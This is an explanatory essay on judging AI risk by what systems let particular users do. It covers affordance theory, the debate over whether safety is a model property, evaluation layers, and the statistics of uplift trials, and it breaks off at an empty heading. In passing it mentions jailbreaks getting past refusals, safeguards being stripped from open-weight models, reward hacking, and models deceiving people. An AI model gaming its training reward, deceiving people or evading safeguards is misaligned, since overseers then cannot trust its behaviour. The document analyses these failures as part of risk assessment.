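# Judging AI Risk by What Systems Let People Do

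## What an affordance is and how it differs from a capability

Affordance analysis is a way of assessing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by asking what a system lets particular people do. The more familiar approach is to test how well an AI model performs by itself. The two approaches can give different results because the same model can be much more useful to one person than to another. Suppose a lawyer and a tenant with no legal training ask the same chatbot for a letter demanding the return of a rental deposit, and get the same draft. The lawyer notices that the draft cites the wrong statute, corrects the citation and sends the letter on her firm's letterhead. The tenant can't spot the mistake, so he sends the draft unchanged, and the landlord replies that the statute has nothing to do with deposits.

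A *model* is a trained program. It contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers adjust using example data until the program turns an input, such as a question, into a useful output. Few people use a model on its own. Most people use a *deployed system*, which is the model together with its interface, its tools (such as web search), its price, the rules on who may have an account, and its *safeguards*. Safeguards are measures that limit what users can obtain from the model, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on accounts.

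A *capability* is something a model can do under test, regardless of who later uses it. An *affordance* is an action that a thing makes possible for a particular user under particular conditions. If a chatbot can write a plausible letter demanding the return of a rental deposit, that is a capability, while actually recovering the deposit with the letter's help is an affordance that a lawyer has and a tenant perhaps does not. *Uplift* is how much better people perform with access to AI than similar people do without it.

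Researchers usually measure capabilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. To measure uplift, they can run a randomised trial, which randomly assigns participants either to a group that gets the AI or to a control group that doesn't. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between the groups' results is evidence that the AI caused it.

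Some AI safety writers use "affordance" for the actions open to the AI itself, such as running code or sending email, but the older and more common meaning is an action that a thing makes possible for the person using it.

### From surfaces to screens

The word "affordance" comes from the psychology of vision. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception*, James J. Gibson made a noun from the verb "to afford" to describe whatever the environment offers an animal, "either for good or ill". His first example is the ground, which affords support if it is nearly level, nearly flat, extended enough and rigid enough. These four properties have to be measured relative to the animal's size and weight, since the surface of a pond supports a water bug but not a cow. Even an exact physical description of a surface is therefore not enough to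 determine whether it affords support. Similarly, a firm surface affords sitting if it is at knee height, which is lower for a child than for an adult.

Gibson also held that an affordance does not change when people's wants change. The gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka thought that a postbox invites people to use it only while they have a letter to post. Gibson replied that the postbox always affords letter-mailing to a person who writes letters "in a community with a postal system". Without collections and sorting offices, the same box would no longer afford mailing anything, even if it were physically unchanged. So even in the founding text, some affordances depend on institutions as well as on bodies.

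People can also get affordances wrong. In Gibson's example, a man mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it, because the door is a barrier whether or not he sees it.

Gibson's examples mostly treat an affordance as something that either exists for a given animal or does not. McGrenere and Ho (2000), in *Affordances*, a review of the concept for software designers, thought this too crude, since a stair that someone can just about climb differs in practice from one that he climbs with ease. They pointed to the psychologist William Warren, who had put numbers on it. Warren divided the height of a stair's riser, R, by the length of the climber's leg, L:

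π = R / L

Here π is the ratio of riser height to leg length, not the circle constant. At one value of π, climbing a given height takes the least energy. At a higher value, nobody can climb the stair on two legs. A 40-centimetre riser gives a π of 0.5 for an adult with an 80-centimetre leg and 0.8 for a child with a 50-centimetre leg, so the same stair can be inconvenient for the adult and nearly unclimbable for the child.

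Warren's ratio illustrates how a capability differs from an affordance. We can learn something about the stair by measuring R alone, but we can't tell who will be able to climb it. A benchmark score has the same limit. The score is still useful because some limits apply to everyone. Nobody can climb a riser three metres high, and nobody will get a usable letter from a model that cannot produce a coherent paragraph of legal prose. In less extreme cases, the outcome depends on the user, and some users can supply what the model lacks, as the lawyer did with the statute.

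Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, brought the word "affordance" into design with his 1988 book *The Psychology of Everyday Things*, and changed its meaning. In the passages that McGrenere and Ho quote, he applied it to the "perceived and actual properties of the thing", and said in an endnote that affordances result from people's mental interpretation of things, based on past experience. By Gibson's definition, a door with no handle and no push plate affords opening to anyone who can push it open, but by Norman's 1988 usage it does not until something about the door shows people which way it moves. McGrenere and Ho reviewed nineteen papers on human-computer interaction and found that eight followed Gibson, six followed Norman, and five used the word in some other way or unclearly.

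Norman later took the blame, writing in *Affordance, Conventions and Design (Part 2)* (1999) that he had meant *perceived* affordances, the actions that users believe to be possible, because those are what a designer cares about. He especially criticized designers who drew an icon on a screen and claimed to have added an affordance. A user with a mouse can click anywhere on the screen, with or without an icon. The icon only shows that clicking there will do something, and it works because users have learned the convention. Locking the mouse button everywhere else, however, would change what the user can do.

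The same distinction applies to AI safeguards. A small-print warning that a chatbot makes mistakes is like the icon, because it may change what people try, but they can still do everything they could before. Closing someone's account or removing web search from the product is like locking the button. Trained refusals are harder to classify, since they stop some users and not others.

Norman (2013) returns to Gibson's view in *The Psychopathology of Everyday Things*, the opening chapter of his revised edition. He insists that an affordance is a relationship between an object and an agent, not a property of the object. Most chairs afford lifting, but a chair does not afford lifting to a person too weak to lift it.

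William Gaver's *Technology Affordances* (1991) had sorted out much of this eight years before Norman's correction, though McGrenere and Ho remark that the paper went largely unnoticed. It kept Gibson's relational definition, under which a cat door affords passage to a cat but not to a person, and separated two questions that Norman had treated as one: whether the user can perform an action, and whether anything the user can perceive indicates that the action is possible. If both answers are yes, the affordance is perceptible. If the action is possible but nothing indicates it, the affordance is hidden. If something suggests an action that is not possible, Gaver calls this a false affordance, an awkward name because his own definition does not count misleading information as an affordance. He calls the remaining case, where the action is impossible and nothing suggests otherwise, a correct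 rejection.

Chatbots have many hidden affordances, because the interface is often little more than an empty box that looks the same whether the model can translate Portuguese, check a contract for missing clauses, or do neither. They also produce false affordances, such as the tenant's letter, which looked like something he could use to win his argument. Gaver added that people discover many affordances by acting, and he called these sequential. Someone grasps a door handle because it looks graspable, feels it give, turns it, and only then finds that the door will open. Chatbot users do the same when they ask a question, read the answer and ask a better question, so a persistent user will find uses that a casual user misses.

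Kaptelinin and Nardi (2012) argued that many current uses of the word "affordance" are incompatible with Gibson's, and that his own concept, built around animals in their environments, has only limited relevance to the study of human-computer interaction. The record supports their first claim. The second matters less here because, for judging risk, we need only Gibson's rule that nobody can say what an object affords without saying to whom.

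### The mechanisms and conditions framework

A rule of that kind is hard to apply without some vocabulary, and the vocabulary researchers now apply to AI comes from the sociologist Jenny Davis. She published a first sketch in 2015 on The Society Pages, a social science site, after a student asked her how a wooden privacy fence differs from a rope strung around a property. Both keep people off the land, but the class decided that the fence tells people to stay out, while the rope politely asks. Davis concluded that analysts had been listing what technologies afford and neglecting how forcefully they afford it. Her sketch used four verbs, which were request, demand, allow and encourage. In the comments, a reader named Nathan Jurgenson asked for whom something is a request rather than a demand.

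In *Theorizing Affordances*, Davis and Chouinard (2016) accepted three criticisms of the literature: its definitions were confused, it treated artefacts as either affording an action or not, and it ignored the variety of people who use them. They addressed the second criticism with six *mechanisms*, adding discourage and refuse to the original four, and the third with three *conditions*. Davis expanded the scheme into a book, *How Artifacts Afford* (2020), whose guiding question is how objects afford, for whom and under what circumstances.

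The six verbs are shorthand for how hard a design pushes, and in which direction. Two of them describe pressure that the design puts on the user from the start:

- A design *requests* an action when it steers people towards it but lets them easily do otherwise. Davis's example in The Society Pages is Facebook's prompt for a profile picture, which people can skip.
- It *demands* an action when people cannot use the thing without it. Facebook at that time would not open an account until the user had chosen a gender.

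Three more describe how the design meets something that the user already wants to do:

- It *encourages* an action by making it easy and attractive compared with the alternatives, as Facebook does by putting the box for a new post in the middle of the page.
- It *discourages* an action by making it harder or less appealing, while leaving it possible.
- It *refuses* an action by blocking it.

In the sixth, a design *allows* an action when people can do it and nothing pushes them toward or away from it. Davis gives the example of running water twice through the same coffee capsule, which the machine permits even though its maker would presumably prefer that people didn't.

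The conditions concern the user. In an interview with Laddapong (2021), *Jenny L. Davis on her book, How Artifacts Afford*, Davis described *perception* as what someone knows about a technology's functions, *dexterity* as the skill and capacity to operate it, and *cultural and institutional legitimacy* as how far the surrounding society supports that person's use of it. Kozlowska (2021), in a summary of *How Artifacts Afford*, explains legitimacy in terms of a person's position in institutions such as the family, the workplace, education and the law. She also explains that the two halves belong together because one technology may request something of one person and demand it of another, or encourage one group and refuse another.

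Gibson holds that an affordance exists whether or not anybody perceives it, but Davis thinks perception helps determine what a technology affords a given person. Both views are useful for assessing risk. An assessment of what might go wrong over several years should include uses that nobody has noticed yet, because users explore and tell each other what they find, while an assessment of what a system does for people this month should count only the uses they know about.

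### One letter, two users

The deposit letter shows the whole scheme at work. Imagine the chatbot as an ordinary commercial product with the features in the table below.

| Mechanism | Feature of the chatbot | For the lawyer | For the tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Questions about the country, the dates of the tenancy and the sum, all optional | She answers every one, knowing that the applicable law depends on the country | He gives the sum and skips the rest, so the draft is generic |
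| Demand | No access without an account and acceptance of the terms of use | She needs her firm's consent first, because the terms cover client data | He ticks the box unread |
| Encourage | A large button that copies the finished letter | She pastes the text into the firm's template and edits it there | He pastes it into an email and sends it |
| Discourage | A warning that the draft may contain errors and that users should consult a lawyer | It has no effect on her, since she is the lawyer | He hesitates, and compares a lawyer's fee with the size of the deposit |
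| Refuse | No letters in the name of a law firm, except from a firm's verified account | She verifies the account, so what she meets is a demand | He cannot get such a letter |
| Allow | Free rewriting of the draft in any tone | She adds a deadline and a threat to sue | He makes it politer |

Nothing about the model changes from one column to the other. A benchmark of legal drafting would give it a single score.

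The conditions explain most of the differences. On perception, the lawyer may know that she can upload the tenancy agreement and have the chatbot quote from it, while the tenant never learns that the option exists. But a tenant who uses chatbots every day could easily know far more about their functions than a partner in a law firm who opened one last week. Dexterity covers the skill of making a precise request and following it up, as well as basic abilities such as typing or reading the language of the interface. Legitimacy affects how the letter is received, since a landlord will probably take more notice of a law firm's letterhead than of an identically worded email from a tenant. It can also restrict the lawyer, whose professional duties may forbid her to enter a client's details at all.

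One difference between these two people doesn't fit neatly into the three conditions. The lawyer caught the wrong statute because she knows housing law, which is neither knowledge of the chatbot's functions nor skill in operating it. *Evaluating Harms from Design Patterns in AI Interfaces*, by Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, adapts the framework to AI and replaces the three conditions with five: cognitive ability, technological proficiency, domain expertise, context of use, and psychological or emotional state. The new list seems worse for leaving out legitimacy. Listing domain expertise separately clearly helps, because when a system answers questions on almost any subject, what users already know about the subject often determines what they can do with the answer.

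Ibrahim and colleagues write the affordance of a design feature *d* as A(*d*), which combines a user action with an intensity ranging from refuse to demand. They write the state of the user separately, as C(user). On Davis's account, A should depend on C(user) as well as *d*, because the feature in the "refuse" row of the table has a different intensity for the lawyer than for the tenant.

That row raises the question of whether people can work around a demand or a refusal, and users of the framework disagree about the answer. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), who include Davis, apply the framework to a company's safety policy in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They rank demand and refuse as the strongest mechanisms because, in their view, people cannot work around them. Davis's 2015 sketch was looser. She wrote that people can rebuff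 even a demand, though with difficulty, and gave the example of owners who "jailbreak" an iPhone to install software that Apple has not approved. The same word now also describes getting a chatbot to answer what its developers trained it to refuse. Under the strict definition, a refusal that a determined user can talk his way past only discourages him, but it is still a refusal for everyone who gives up at the first attempt. That seems the better way to describe it, and it means that any statement of a safeguard's strength has to specify which user it is supposed to stop.

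Uplift is different again, because it depends on what a person could have done without the system. The lawyer could have written her letter without AI in perhaps half an hour, so the chatbot mainly saved her some time. The tenant might not have written one at all. If his letter works, he has gained more from the chatbot than she did, even though her letter is better. If it fails because it cites the wrong statute, he has gained nothing. An assessor who wants to know the best result anyone could get with the system should therefore watch people like the lawyer. To find out how many more people can now do something they couldn't do before, the assessor has to watch people like the tenant and know how they would have managed without the system.

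## The argument over whether safety is a property of the model

*AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, argues that testing a model alone can't fully settle whether a system is safe, because what the system makes possible depends on who is using it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that almost everyone in the field tacitly assumed the opposite. Companies invested in *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a model before its release to find out what harm it can do. Researchers tried to make trained refusals harder to break. Some safety advocates wanted to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Policymakers looked for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous, and settled on 10²⁶ operations, which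 Narayanan and Kapoor considered rather arbitrary.

The essay is mainly about misuse, a word that for its authors covers students cheating on homework as well as crime. Their argument has three steps:

1. Whether an output does harm depends on context, meaning who asked for it, why, and what they do with it.
2. Someone who means harm can use a model without showing it that context.
3. A model therefore can't reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If it refuses, it turns away innocent users, and if it complies, it helps criminals.

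They conclude that defences against misuse have to be mainly outside the model.

### What the model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests, they found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person from public information. But such an email may say only that a project deadline is close and that the recipient should open the attached file, as many ordinary office emails do. The harm is in the attachment, which the criminal adds afterwards and the model has no access to. A developer could therefore guarantee that a model never writes phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

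The criminal in this example does not need a jailbreak, because he isn't asking for anything the developers trained the model to refuse. Better refusal training might well make jailbreaks harder, but it would not stop him.

Disinformation works the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research finding that true but misleading material on social media increased vaccine hesitancy fifty times as much as false material did. A propagandist can therefore ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing himself.

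They extended the argument to biological weapons. Information on how to create pathogens was already on the internet, they wrote, and the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary biology, so a model guaranteed never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Researchers have since tested these factual claims from 2024 in trials, both on paper and in the laboratory.

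The second step of the argument is stronger for some users than for others. An experienced fraudster can divide a scheme into pieces that each look innocent and ask for them one at a time. A beginner who needs the model to plan the whole scheme has to describe it, which gives the model the context. An AI agent told to run an entire phishing campaign also has the context, because it both writes the email and builds the fake login page. Hiding the context takes skill, which is often lacking in the people AI might help most.

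A system can also get context from outside the request. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) accepts that the same request can be harmless from one person and harmful from another, and that attackers can easily invent an innocent background in a prompt. It proposes using evidence that is harder to fake, such as a user's verified employer or the identity checks that banks make on their customers. A virologist at a known institute would then get answers that a stranger would not. This seems workable for specialised biology, but it would do much less to prevent phishing, because almost anyone can have an ordinary reason to write an email about a deadline.

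### When refusing everyone is worth it

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Some material, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful whatever anyone does with it, and they think it is important to train models to refuse to produce it. Another exception is copyrighted text that a model has memorised and would repeat.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed a third exception, intimate images of people made without their consent. A reader pointed out that these images follow the rule, and they corrected this in a footnote. The model has no information about whether the person in the image has consented, so it can avoid making non-consensual images only by refusing to make any intimate images. Many developers have chosen this, and Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a worthwhile trade-off, whereas refusing to write any emails would be hard to justify.

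The correction affects the main argument, because it means that a refusal can be sensible even when the model can't tell good requests from bad ones. Whether it is sensible depends on the costs. Suppose that a share *p* of the requests of some kind come from people who would do harm. Refusing all of them is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

where *H* is the average harm that refusing one of these people prevents, and *B* is the average benefit that each of the other users loses. If one in a thousand requests for a business email comes from a fraudster, refusal is worthwhile only if stopping his email is worth more than 999 ordinary ones. It almost certainly isn't, especially as he can write the email himself, which makes *H* small. For intimate images, *H* is much larger and *B* is probably smaller. For child sexual abuse material *p* is 1, so the right-hand side is zero and the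 model should always refuse.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommended

In the first of the essay's four recommendations, Narayanan and Kapoor say defenders should concentrate on the places where attackers use a model's output. They think the best protection against phishing is the email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses that have been improving for a couple of decades, and these work whether a person or a model wrote the email.

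They also want assessors to estimate marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already pose. They judged that the open-weight models of early 2024 added little risk in the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in non-consensual intimate imagery. They thought closed models might have one advantage, because the company can monitor how people use them. An analyst reviewing hundreds of queries from one account has far more evidence of the user's intent than a model judging a single query, and after an attack, the attack itself may be further evidence.

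The essay's third recommendation is to change the purpose of red-teaming. It says testers should find out what attackers have newly become able to do, so that defenders have time to prepare, instead of asking whether a model can be misused, since any model can be. One example is an automated attack that gathers information from social media, writes the phishing email, takes over the victim's account, steals their data and hides its traces.

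Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead this work. A developer that built the strongest possible attack on top of its own model might discover that it was selling a hacking tool it could not fix, so it has an incentive not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor added that outside testers need scrutiny too. Until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on biological risk had come from groups that depended on a few funders in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement.

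Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested that people go on treating safety as a property of models because it would be convenient if it were one. A company could certify a model before release, and everyone would know when the company was liable. If the defences are outside the model, other people have to pay for them, and Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no legal tool for making developers pay their share.

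### O'Keefe's reply, and three claims that are easy to confuse

Two months later the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*. He thought the essay made some important points and some incorrect ones. He argued that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful.

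O'Keefe can accept all three steps of the argument: harm depends on context, criminals can hide the context, and the model therefore can't tell who means harm. But he thinks it can still be worth changing the model, as the case of intimate images shows.

He also means something weaker by "model property". For Narayanan and Kapoor, safety would be a property of the model if people could judge it without specifying a context. For O'Keefe it is enough that changing the model is sometimes a good way to make people safer. The essay's own exceptions meet his definition, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Three different claims are involved:

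- Nobody can assess safety by examining the model alone.
- Nobody can make a system safer by changing the model.
- Changing the model is not enough by itself to make a system safe.

The claim about assessment is partly right. A test can show that something is out of everyone's reach, like the three-metre riser, but otherwise it doesn't show who will benefit. The system tested may also differ from the product people use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that access to web search affects a model's answers, and notes that benchmarks often test the model through a programming interface that most users never use.

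Changing the model sometimes helps, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim otherwise. They wrote that red-teaming and alignment are not useless.

Hardly anyone disputes that changing the model is not enough by itself. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) distinguishes controls on a model's training data, controls on the trained model's parameters or internal representations, and controls on inputs, outputs and actions after release. Each can fail in its own way when developers rely on it alone, so the paper recommends combining them. Because the controls applied after release can fail too, the weakness of model-level defences is not enough to establish Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger recommendation that defences against misuse should be *primarily* outside the model.

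Developments in biology have complicated that recommendation. According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load bearing*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, companies used to say that their models had no dangerous capabilities. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI began saying that their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They now relied on filters to block dangerous answers and on security to prevent theft of the models' parameters. The post's author thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had given decent evidence for their filters, that DeepMind had disclosed almost nothing about its own, and that xAI's claims were dubious.

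A filter is outside the model, so in one respect the companies had moved in the direction Narayanan and Kapoor recommended. But a filter that reads only the question and the answer has no more information about the user than the model has. Moving a defence out of the model helps with the problem Narayanan and Kapoor identified only if it brings in new information, as identity checks, account histories and scans of attachments do. Anyone who steals a model or downloads an open-weight one can also run it without the filters, and is then limited mainly by what the model itself can and will do. A developer about to release an open-weight model therefore has few ways to reduce misuse other than changing the model.

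The argument from hidden context is also much weaker outside misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it applied, less strongly, to many other failures, such as accidents and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its developers wanted. If a model deceives people when nobody has asked it to, examining the model is an obvious place to start, because the problem is not missing information about the user's purpose.

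### Three layers of evaluation

Five months before the essay appeared, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a way to account for context in safety testing. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divided evaluation into three layers. The *capability* layer covers the AI system and its technical parts, including outputs, training data and filters, so it includes more than what a model can do. The *human interaction* layer covers whether the system works for the people using it, which of them it works for, and how it affects them. The *systemic impact* layer covers effects on society, the economy and the natural environment.

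Their example is misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a system produces false statements. Whether those statements deceive anyone depends on who reads them, in what setting, and whether the product labels them clearly, so finding out requires studying people. Whether they damage public knowledge depends on wider conditions, such as whether a society has institutions that check facts. For the deposit letter, an evaluator could count how often the chatbot cites the wrong statute, then watch whether tenants notice the mistake and get their money back, and later find out whether landlords have begun to ignore such letters because they receive so many.

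Weidinger and colleagues call capability evaluation "critical, but insufficient". Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, as the layers aren't intended as a sequence. Some methods belong to more than one layer. When a tester gets dangerous material out of a chatbot, the material is evidence about capability, and how hard it was to get is evidence about human interaction.

The group then collected the evaluations of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to October 10, 2023. Most were in the capability layer, and evaluations of human interaction and systemic impact were rare. Three quarters of the evaluations dealt with text. The group found only four for audio and none for video.

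A list of what one group happens to know could easily be lopsided. The following year, many of the same researchers published a more systematic search, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). They searched academic databases, policy organisations' websites and companies' own documentation, and invited submissions from other researchers. The search covered only English-language publications. It found more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 15, 2023, and most again examined the model's outputs in isolation. The researchers suggest several reasons: developers mostly report capability tests when they announce a model, AI practitioners are used to automated benchmarks, and outsiders can usually query a model but can't inspect its training data or filters.

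This appears to be the latest count by layer. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) reviewed more material, covering 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources. But they deliberately left out evaluations of effects on people and society, so their results can't show whether evaluations at the upper two layers have become more common. They found that developers' own reporting on social impact was sparse, and declining on bias and environmental impact.

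More recent papers suggest the imbalance remains. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) reports that safety evaluations still mostly test single prompts and responses. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that when people take part, they usually act as judges. Google, for example, asked experts whether two versions of its Gemini model could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This measured the quality of the answers but couldn't show whether they would enable anyone to do more.

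The counts can mislead, because a benchmark takes far fewer resources to produce than a study of people, and one good trial may be worth more than twenty benchmarks. A count of zero is more informative than a small count because, as Rauh and colleagues point out, a developer who wants to test for that risk has no published evaluation ready to use.

### The sociotechnical gap

Weidinger and colleagues use the term *sociotechnical gap* for what evaluators miss when they examine only a system's technical components. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe three of its causes in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*.

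Most tests are static, meaning they cover one prompt and one response, but some harms build up over many conversations. In one hypothetical case, a student talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply would pass a safety test, yet the student gradually comes to depend on the companion.

Most tests also assume that all users are alike. But the authors cite evidence that models refuse dangerous requests more or less readily depending on who they take the user to be.

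The remaining problem is validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. An evaluator can find manipulative language in a model's answer without learning whether the answer changed anyone's mind. To find that out, researchers have to measure people's beliefs, decisions or feelings and link them to what the model did.

Ibrahim and colleagues think static tests, which need no human participants, work well for material that is harmful in itself, such as toxic or illegal content. These cases resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions. They also propose that once an experiment has shown how a certain kind of answer affects people, evaluators can look for that kind of answer with an automated test. If so, studies of people can make model tests more informative, and evaluators needn't repeat the human study for every new model. The link between the kind of answer and its effect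 might weaken as models and users change.

Some evidence of a gap between test results and harm in deployment reflects the choice of benchmark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained models to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, although their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The report infers that some harms appear only in deployment. But the researchers found these errors by testing the models, without observing users, so a better model test would have caught them.

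### Upstream and downstream safety

Engineers who work on aircraft, cars and medical devices have long assessed safety in the context where a product will be used. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this *downstream* safety, and use *upstream* safety for work on general-purpose models before anyone has decided what they will be used for. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

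A downstream engineer starts from a *hazard*, a situation that could lead to harm, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose. The engineer works back to the faults that could cause the hazard and adds protections, often so that no single fault can cause it alone. The result is a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting. Upstream assessors start from what the model can do, then test the model and adjust it based on the results.

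A standard for cars permits analysing a component without knowing its use, but McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a manufacturer might fit at each wheel, on an axle, or only at the rear. Covering every arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The two traditions also differ widely on what failure rate is acceptable. Downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure per million hours of operation, while evaluations of AI models have reported jailbreaks succeeding tens of per cent of the time. McDermid and colleagues do not call this unacceptable, though the rates look alarming. Whether such rates are acceptable depends on how the model is used, which the upstream frameworks mostly leave out.

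They think each side can help the other. Upstream testers can discover general ways models go wrong, and downstream engineers can work out what each would mean in a particular product. For instance, models often perform worse when conditions differ from those in their training data, so an engineer working on a self-driving car would ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to put the car on an unsafe path. Downstream engineers also have long experience with failures that affect several protections at once. If a company uses one AI model to check another and both learned from the same data, they may miss the same problems.

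McDermid and colleagues propose a similar division of work between regulators. A maritime authority would judge an AI voyage planner, because it knows ships. A national AI regulator would handle direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence elections. It would also handle risks that cut across industries, such as an AI failure that disrupts the booking systems for ships, trains and aircraft on the same day, because the maritime authority has neither the power nor the capacity to deal with them.

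## How to measure what a system makes possible

A testable claim about an affordance names an action, a group of users, the conditions they work under, and a *baseline*, which is what the comparison group may use instead. Without these details, a claim such as "a chatbot helps people with legal problems" can't be tested, because almost any result would fit it. For the deposit letter, a testable claim could be that tenants with no legal training who have the free chatbot for an hour will cite the right statute more often than similar tenants with an hour of internet access and no AI.

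Changing any of these can change the result. If the action is getting the deposit back, the researcher has to wait for landlords to reply, and a correct citation may not matter much. If the users are lawyers, the chatbot may make no difference to accuracy. The conditions include the one-hour limit and the use of the free version, which may lack web search. The baseline is probably the easiest to choose badly. A chatbot looks much more impressive compared with a blank page than with a tenants' association that offers a good template for free.

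Even careful definitions can leave out the baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. This definition specifies the action and the users, but it gives no baseline, and "significantly" is vague. A higher threshold is clearer. It applies to models that a well-resourced team could use to do work that "would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists", so the baseline is the same team without the specialist.

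Open-weight models make it harder to say who the users are. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts them into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools. Skilled developers can retrain part of a model on a single machine. Professional teams can retrain all of it, and a few well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the model's developer. But once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the result, ordinary users can download it, so a trial that gave them only the original model would understate what they can do.

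### Comparing two success rates

Suppose a researcher runs the tenant trial, and 20 of 100 people succeed without the chatbot and 30 of 100 with it. Call the success rates *p*₀ and *p*₁. Researchers commonly compare them in one of these ways:

- The *risk difference* is *p*₁ − *p*₀, here 10 percentage points.
- The *risk ratio* is *p*₁ / *p*₀, here 1.5.
- The *odds ratio* uses odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It is [*p*₁ / (1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)], here about 0.43 ÷ 0.25, or 1.7.

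"Risk" is a term from medical statistics and means only the chance of the outcome, even when the outcome is welcome.

Odds ratios are common in research because logistic regression, a standard method for adjusting for differences between participants, produces them. They are also easy to misread. A trial of AI help with biology tasks reported an odds ratio of 4.7, and it is tempting to conclude that people with AI were 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of people succeed without AI, that would mean 94% succeed with it. The correct calculation starts from odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives 1.175, and turning those odds back into a rate gives 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%. In general,

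*p*₁ = OR × *p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀ + OR × *p*₀)

where OR is the odds ratio. The same 4.7 describes very different changes depending on the starting point:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk difference | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.47% | 0.37 points | 4.7 |
| 5% | 19.8% | 14.8 points | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54.0% | 34.0 points | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 32.5 points | 1.6 |

An odds ratio of 4.7 means roughly "4.7 times as likely" only when success is rare. Readers therefore can't tell much from an odds ratio about how much harm or good to expect unless they also know the control group's success rate. The risk difference is the most useful of the three measures for this, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the number of extra successes.

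All these figures are estimates from a sample. Researchers show how far off they might be with a *confidence interval*, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in, usually, 95% of repeated trials. For a risk difference with *m* people in each group, the usual approximation is

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) ± 1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*m* + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*m*]

With 100 tenants in each group, the interval runs from about −2 to +22 percentage points. It includes zero, so the trial has not clearly shown that the chatbot helps. The chatbot could still help a lot, since adding 22 points to a success rate of 20% would more than double it, though readers often take a result like this to mean "no effect". With 1,000 tenants in each group and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 6 to 14 points.

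Trials must be much larger when success is rare. A researcher would need roughly 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2% at the conventional significance level. If the task is a serious attack, the researcher also can't let anyone complete it. Researchers therefore tend to measure separate steps on which people succeed more often, and then have to argue from those results to a conclusion about the whole task.

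That argument can go wrong in both directions. If an attack has five independent steps, each with a 40% chance of success, the whole attack succeeds about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). If AI raises one step to 80%, the total doubles to about 2%. If it raises every step to just 50%, which would look unimpressive in a trial of any one step, the total triples to about 3%. But if one step is practically impossible for the people in question, help with the other four makes no difference. Tse and colleagues tell assessors to pay particular attention to "bottleneck capabilities", the ones that most directly decide whether the harm can happen at all.

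### From success rates to harm

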